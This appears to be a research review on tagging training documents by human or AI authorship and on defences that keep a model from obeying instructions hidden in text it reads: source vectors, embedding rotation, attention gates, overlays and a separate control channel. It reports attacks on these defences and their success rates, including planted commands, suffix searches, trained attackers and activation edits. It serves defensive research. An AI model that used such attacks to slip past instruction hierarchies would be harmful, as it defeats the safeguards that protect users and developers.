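On these figures, an "AI" verdict is roughly 9,400 times as likely for an AI document as for a human one. If a model gave the text that much weight, and 0.1% of the documents tagged human were by an AI, a tagged document with an "AI" verdict would still have a 90% chance of being by an AI. Keeping that chance below 10% would require that at most about one in 85,000 documents tagged human be by an AI. However, the 9,400 figure is a weak estimate because it rests on a single false alarm. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that a commercial detector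 had labelled human. If that is the true false-alarm rate and the model still catches 97% of AI text, the ratio is about 200 and the chance of an AI author falls from 90% to 16%.

Where records of how a document was made exist, they would be a better basis for labeling the training data than such a model. If half the collection were AI-written and the model missed 3% of that half, AI systems would have written about 3% of the documents under the human tag, not far from the 5% in the example. A detector that sees only the text also can't separate two authors who write alike, so the human tag would come to mean "text that this detector accepts", including any AI writing that passes.

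### Do models use what they can detect?

Desai and colleagues asked models about whole documents, averaging 751 words, and the models explained their reasoning before answering. A model continuing a text may not use the same information. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found a large gap between these two cases in smaller models.

Laubrock tested six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, each before and after post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant. The test texts were short chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries in German, all in human and AI versions. Given one AI text and one human text, a probe on a typical model's activations picked out the AI text about 83% of the time for chats, 97% for newspaper articles and over 99% for summaries. Classifiers based on word frequencies did at least as well, so the differences were easy to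 detect.

The models' own answers were often close to chance or worse. Post-training reduced accuracy on average. After it, Qwen3-8B ranked newspaper pairs correctly only about 24% of the time, so it had detected a real difference but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Even larger models did poorly in a pilot test with the chats, where GPT-5.4 recognized at most 7% of its own messages and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. The short messages, at most 25 words each, and the newer models in Desai and colleagues' study probably explain much of the contrast with that study's results.

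Signs of AI writing also differed between kinds of text. For the Gemma and Qwen models, a probe trained on the newspaper articles tended to rank human text in the chats as more AI-like than AI text. A model that applied the signs of one genre to another could therefore override a correct human tag.

Another of Laubrock's experiments comes closer to the question of how models weigh a label against a text. The prompt stated that AI systems had written either 20% or 80% of the texts in the study. By Bayes' rule, moving from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds of "AI" by 16 for every text, because

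(80/20) ÷ (20/80) = 16

The base models, which had no post-training, multiplied the odds by only 1.2 to 4. Five of the six post-trained models overreacted, by factors from about 40 to more than 50,000. The size of the effect also depended on wording, and post-trained models gave more extreme odds in general. So a model might not weigh an honest tag as the formula prescribes, and might give it too little weight before post-training and too much afterwards. However, a model has to interpret a stated percentage, whereas training on millions of tagged documents would teach it directly how much the tag helps.

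Neither study tested whether information about authorship can override a tag. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) provides the closest evidence that such information affects a model's predictions. Five chat models processed each other's answers to the same 20 prompts, always in the assistant's turn, so the role marker was the same. Every model made more confident predictions on its own answers than on any other model's. Llama-3.1-70B showed this difference even when its own answers were in the user's turn, so a marker that pointed to a different author didn't remove it. Llama's base version did not show the difference.

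Part of the cause seems to be that a model finds its own text predictable, which makes its next predictions more confident. This is different from the model concluding that an AI wrote the text and imitating one. Still, a chatbot writing under a human tag would constantly process its own text, and nobody has tested how that changes the tag's effect.

Text may override a tag less easily than the formula suggests. Higuchi and colleagues found that training with headers can make a model worse at guessing the source of a short text. A model that nearly always receives an authorship tag may therefore be slow to notice when the text conflicts with it.

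A developer could test this by putting the human tag before AI-written openings of increasing length and comparing the probabilities of a known human continuation and a known AI one. If the AI continuation becomes the more probable one after 50 words, the tag is too weak for most purposes. The same test is worth running with real human openings that detectors mistake for AI text, because following the text instead of the tag is clearly an error there.

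Training can also make the tag a better predictor of what comes next than the preceding text. Castillo and colleagues splice segments of their training documents so that the model has to rely more on its control signal, which they supply separately from the text. With ordinary tags, a developer could join an AI-written opening to a human-written passage and put a correct human tag between them. The model would then lower its loss by following the latest tag instead of the earlier style. This only teaches the model to discount text before the tag, so in use the tag would have to come directly before the point where the model starts writing, not just at the top of the document.

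## Can the authorship signal travel outside the text?

A reserved tag and a plain-text header are both part of the token sequence, so the model receives them in the same stream as text written by strangers. A developer can avoid this by giving the model a second input alongside the usual list of token ids. This input could be a list of the same length that gives the source of each token, such as 0 for the developer's words and 1 for words from a web page. The software that assembles the prompt fills in this list, and nothing written on the page can change it.

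Researchers developed most of these designs to stop models from obeying instructions hidden in documents. None of the experiments used authorship labels.

### Marking every token

In *Instructional Segment Embedding*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave a model one extra learned vector for each of four sources: the system message, the user, outside data and the model's own output. The model adds the source's vector to the vector of every token:

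input vector = token vector + source vector

The model therefore receives the word "human" as one vector in a system message and a different one on a web page. If each vector has 4,096 numbers, the method adds only 16,384 parameters. Every token carries the mark, so the signal remains at the end of a long document, where a single tag at the top may have lost influence.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B on ordinary instructions, without examples of attacks, and then planted commands to print "hacked" in the text it was given to process. The model resisted four simple attacks 50.6% of the time on average with reserved tokens between the parts of the prompt, and 66.4% of the time with source vectors. When the training data included attacks, both versions resisted over 99% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that source vectors offer limited protection against attackers who adapt to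 them.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the vectors of data tokens instead of adding something to them. They take the numbers in pairs and turn each pair by 90 degrees:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

For example, the pair (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters, but the model needs some further training to learn what the rotation means.

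To test this, the researchers put an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model gets a high separation score if it follows the instruction in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part. Rotation raised the scores of six models by between 12.3 and 44.1 points, compared with ordinary versions that had reserved tokens around each part. The largest gain was on a Mistral model that also became worse at following legitimate test instructions (from 45.0% to 25.3%), though the other models' usefulness changed little. In another test, the researchers gave only the planted instruction's tokens their normal, unrotated vectors, and the model followed the instruction almost twice as often. This is good evidence that the rotation itself has an effect.

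Zverev and colleagues also retested source vectors and found no consistent improvement over reserved tokens. On Qwen3-8B, the separation score was 45.3% with reserved tokens, 34.7% with source vectors and 71.4% with rotation. With either source vectors or rotation, simple classifiers could perfectly tell instructions from data at the first layer, but source vectors lost their advantage in later layers. So a mark that nobody can forge may still have little influence on the model's output.

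### Keeping the mark effective

*Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) addresses this problem by adding the source signal at every layer instead of only at the input. Penman's *Semantic Overlays* (2026) does something similar without changing the original model. Small trained networks adjust the model's internal activations only at the positions that the surrounding software marks. With a mark that means "do not execute instructions here", Qwen3.5-9B's separation score rose from 24.3% to 98.8%.

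Penman also fine-tuned the same model on the same data with two new reserved tokens around the outside text. The fine-tuned model's separation score was almost as high, at 98.1%, but it followed only 68.4% of legitimate test instructions, against 93.1% with the overlay. That difference may come from fine-tuning the model itself, which the overlay avoids. None of the tests included forged reserved tokens, so the similar separation scores leave out the case where a mark outside the text should help most.

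Unforgeable marks don't stop every attack either. An attacker with the model's weights could search for text that weakened the model's response to the mark, and succeeded on 72% of Penman's test items. Further training against such attacks reduced the success rate to 14%.

Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, leave the token vectors alone and change the model's attention, the mechanism that decides how much each earlier token counts. Each attention head, one of the many small units that do this, learns how far to turn down each source:

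new weight ∝ old weight × gate for the token's source

If an attention head divides its attention equally between the user's request and a planted instruction, a gate of 1 on the request and 0.1 on the instruction changes the shares to 91% and 9%. On GPT-OSS-20B, this requires training only 18,432 parameters. The most successful attacker that Shilov and colleagues trained succeeded 97% of the time against the undefended model and 10% of the time against the gated model.

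Shilov and colleagues also found serious problems with a version of GPT-OSS-20B that they had trained with ASIDE's rotation. It completed only 10% of tasks in the AgentDojo agent benchmark because it rarely made usable tool calls. On a test of difficult exam questions that included five worked examples, it scored 52.1%, compared with 68.3% for the original model. They suspect that the problems came from the narrow training data, which consisted of single questions and answers. If so, longer and more varied training might fix them.

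If all tokens have the same source, the gates multiply everything equally and cancel out, so a model can't use them to identify the author of a single-author document. Added or rotated vectors don't have this problem.

### A channel for text that doesn't exist yet

Marks on existing tokens describe what the model is reading. An authorship tag also has to influence what it writes next. The model that Castillo and colleagues built, Mancelle-3B, has a separate input for this purpose. It has about 3 billion parameters, and they trained it from scratch in the following way:

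1. They cut the training documents into short segments, mostly 128 tokens long as counted by Google's Gemma tokenizer.
2. They ran each segment through a Gemma model and a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's activations into thousands of separate features. Many of these correspond to a recognizable topic or style.
3. From 65,536 features, they kept 16,261 that seemed consistent and useful. They grouped similar ones and selected 844 groups, or units, as the vocabulary of the control channel.
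4. For each segment, they listed up to 48 units that were active in it and up to 48 that were not.
5. An encoder, a second network as deep as the main one, processes this list. The main network reads the result through cross-attention, which lets one network draw on another's output. Nothing flows back, so the text can't alter the encoder's output.

The main network predicts each segment from the earlier text and the list of units for that segment. To make it rely on the list, Castillo and colleagues cut the documents at 15% of the segment boundaries and shuffled the continuations, so an article about bridges might turn into a recipe. The earlier text is then misleading, but the list still describes what follows. At these cuts, the inactive units on the list are those the original continuation would have activated most strongly.

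When people use the model, the next segment doesn't exist yet, so they can't compute its units. The model therefore also learns to predict those units and uses its predictions as the signal. A developer can steer the model by partly or completely replacing these predictions with a chosen set of units. They can derive the set from examples that do and don't express a concept, or have a small trained program derive it from a one-sentence description.

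A weaker form of this idea can be applied to an existing model. *System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers* (Li, 2026) added cross-attention layers to a frozen model so that it could attend separately to the system prompt. This changed how the model followed instructions and responded to attacks, but the effects depended on the task.

### Does the steering survive attacks?

Castillo and colleagues steered models towards 50 concepts, such as terms related to electrical circuits, while asking unrelated questions. Another language model rated how strongly the concept came through, from 0 to 2. The attacks added something to each question to remove the concept without spoiling the answer:

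- In the suffix search, a language model proposed up to eight instructions per concept, and the search kept those that worked.
- The trained attacker was a small language model that practised writing suffixes for 40 rounds of reinforcement learning.
- In the vector attack, the researchers optimized four input vectors that didn't have to correspond to real tokens.

These are the concept scores:

| Steering method | No attack | Suffix search | Trained attacker | Vector attack |
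|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, units from examples | 1.33 | 1.23 | 1.33 | 1.06 |
| Mancelle-3B, units from a description | 1.16 | 1.02 | 1.16 | 0.97 |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned on steering prompts | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.14 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned on lists of units | 1.26 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompt only | 1.24 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompt only | 1.22 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

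The scores without an attack come from the suffix search run and differed slightly in the other runs. After the suffix search, Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its steering with one method and 88% with the other. Qwen and SmolLM3, which are stronger models but were steered only with prompts, kept 26% and 19%. The two fine-tuned Pythia models kept 85% and 73%.

Training a model to follow steering in its prompt already helps a lot against simple attacks. The Pythia model fine-tuned on steering prompts scored higher than Mancelle-3B after the suffix search (1.41 against 1.23), though Castillo and colleagues note that the comparison favours the Pythia model because its test prompts had the same form as its training prompts. The separate channel's advantage is clearer against stronger attacks.

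Because Pythia had different pretraining, the researchers also trained a 412-million-parameter version of Mancelle and a 399-million-parameter ordinary model on the same documents. After the attacks, the smaller Mancelle scored between 1.25 and 1.50 when steered with units from examples, while no steering method on the ordinary model scored above 0.83. But the ordinary model kept a similar share of its steering, and ended lower mainly because it started lower. This experiment is therefore better evidence that the channel steers strongly than that it resists attack.

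Neither comparison isolates the effect of keeping the signal out of the text. The ordinary model was pretrained without the units, and Pythia was given them only in fine-tuning. A fairer comparison would use a model trained with the same units as reserved tokens in its text throughout pretraining. Part of Mancelle's advantage may come from learning the signals early, and a model could learn a reserved authorship tag early too.

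### Costs and weak points

Mancelle-3B scored slightly lower than the fine-tuned Pythia on a combined set of benchmarks, 0.317 against 0.338. Castillo and colleagues attribute this to repeating the training data nearly ten times. That doesn't readily explain the larger gap at the smaller size, 0.154 against 0.221, where both models trained on the same documents. Part of the reason may be that the encoder uses up parameters, which leaves the smaller Mancelle with a shallower and narrower main network than the comparison model has.

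Labelling also took 5–10% of the computing budget, even though the researchers reused the labelled data. They estimate that labelling enough fresh text would take about half as much computation as pretraining. With an authorship channel, developers could skip this step wherever records already show who wrote a document.

The channel gives little protection against someone who can change the model's internal activations. Castillo and colleagues subtracted a concept's direction from the activations and removed 39% of the steering produced by examples, about as much as for the other kinds of steering, while the answers stayed reasonably fluent. Anyone running an open model can do this, though not someone who can only put text on a web page.

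The self-predicted units have a less obvious weakness. The model computes them from the text, so a stranger's text might influence the channel indirectly. Castillo and colleagues expect that exploiting this would require access to the model's internals. Their attacks barely tested this weakness, though, because they ran at the highest steering strength, where the chosen units replace the predictions. At half that strength, there was little steering to attack, since the concept score was 0.37, compared with 0.27 without steering.

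A developer could avoid this weakness by always setting the author directly instead of letting the model predict it. If the model predicted the author, a very good proof could again lead it to choose "AI", and the channel would pass that guess on to the main network.

### From features of a text to facts about its author

Every unit in Mancelle's channel describes something that another model detected in the text. Authorship is a fact about the text's origin, which the text may not show. Nobody has tested whether a separate channel works for such facts, and there are two reasons to expect conveying them to be harder than conveying detected features.

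The first concerns how much the model gains from using the channel. Let C be the earlier text, Y the next segment and F the signal. Castillo and colleagues prove that the most the signal can save in training loss is

H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F)

where H measures how uncertain Y still is, here in bits. As with a reserved tag, the model learns to use the signal only as far as it helps to predict the coming text, so an authorship label saves nothing where human and AI documents read exactly alike.

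A label with two values can save at most one bit over a whole document, because one bit is enough to state it, whereas choosing 12 of the 844 units could convey up to about 88 bits per segment. The opening sentences may also reveal the author, which leaves the label less to add later. The channel may still be useful for authorship, since the good and bad tokens in earlier experiments had a strong effect while carrying at most one bit each. But the one-bit limit makes splicing more important, because each switch between a human and an AI passage gives the label new information to convey.

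The second reason is that Mancelle's signals were computed directly from the segments they described, so the model could learn to rely on them completely. With authorship labels, the model would again have to allow for labelling mistakes, because sending the labels through a separate channel doesn't correct them.

An experiment by Penman comes closest to testing a label that contradicts the text. It marked a piece of Racket code as Python. When asked which snippet was in Python, the model chose the marked one, and when asked to copy it, the model rewrote the program in Python. An outside mark can therefore override plain evidence in the text. However, Penman had trained the mark on examples of this kind of behaviour, and developers know what Python code should look like. A developer can't write similar examples for "the proof a person would have found" without knowing how such a proof differs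 from an AI's.

The simplest design to try for authorship would probably be closer to Wu and colleagues' source vectors than to Mancelle. The developer would add a "human", "AI" or "unknown" vector to every token throughout pretraining, and then mark each retrieved page by its author and the model's answer as human. A page couldn't change the marks on the answer, which the model would receive again with every word it wrote, though the model would still read a sentence such as "An AI wrote everything below" if the page contained one.
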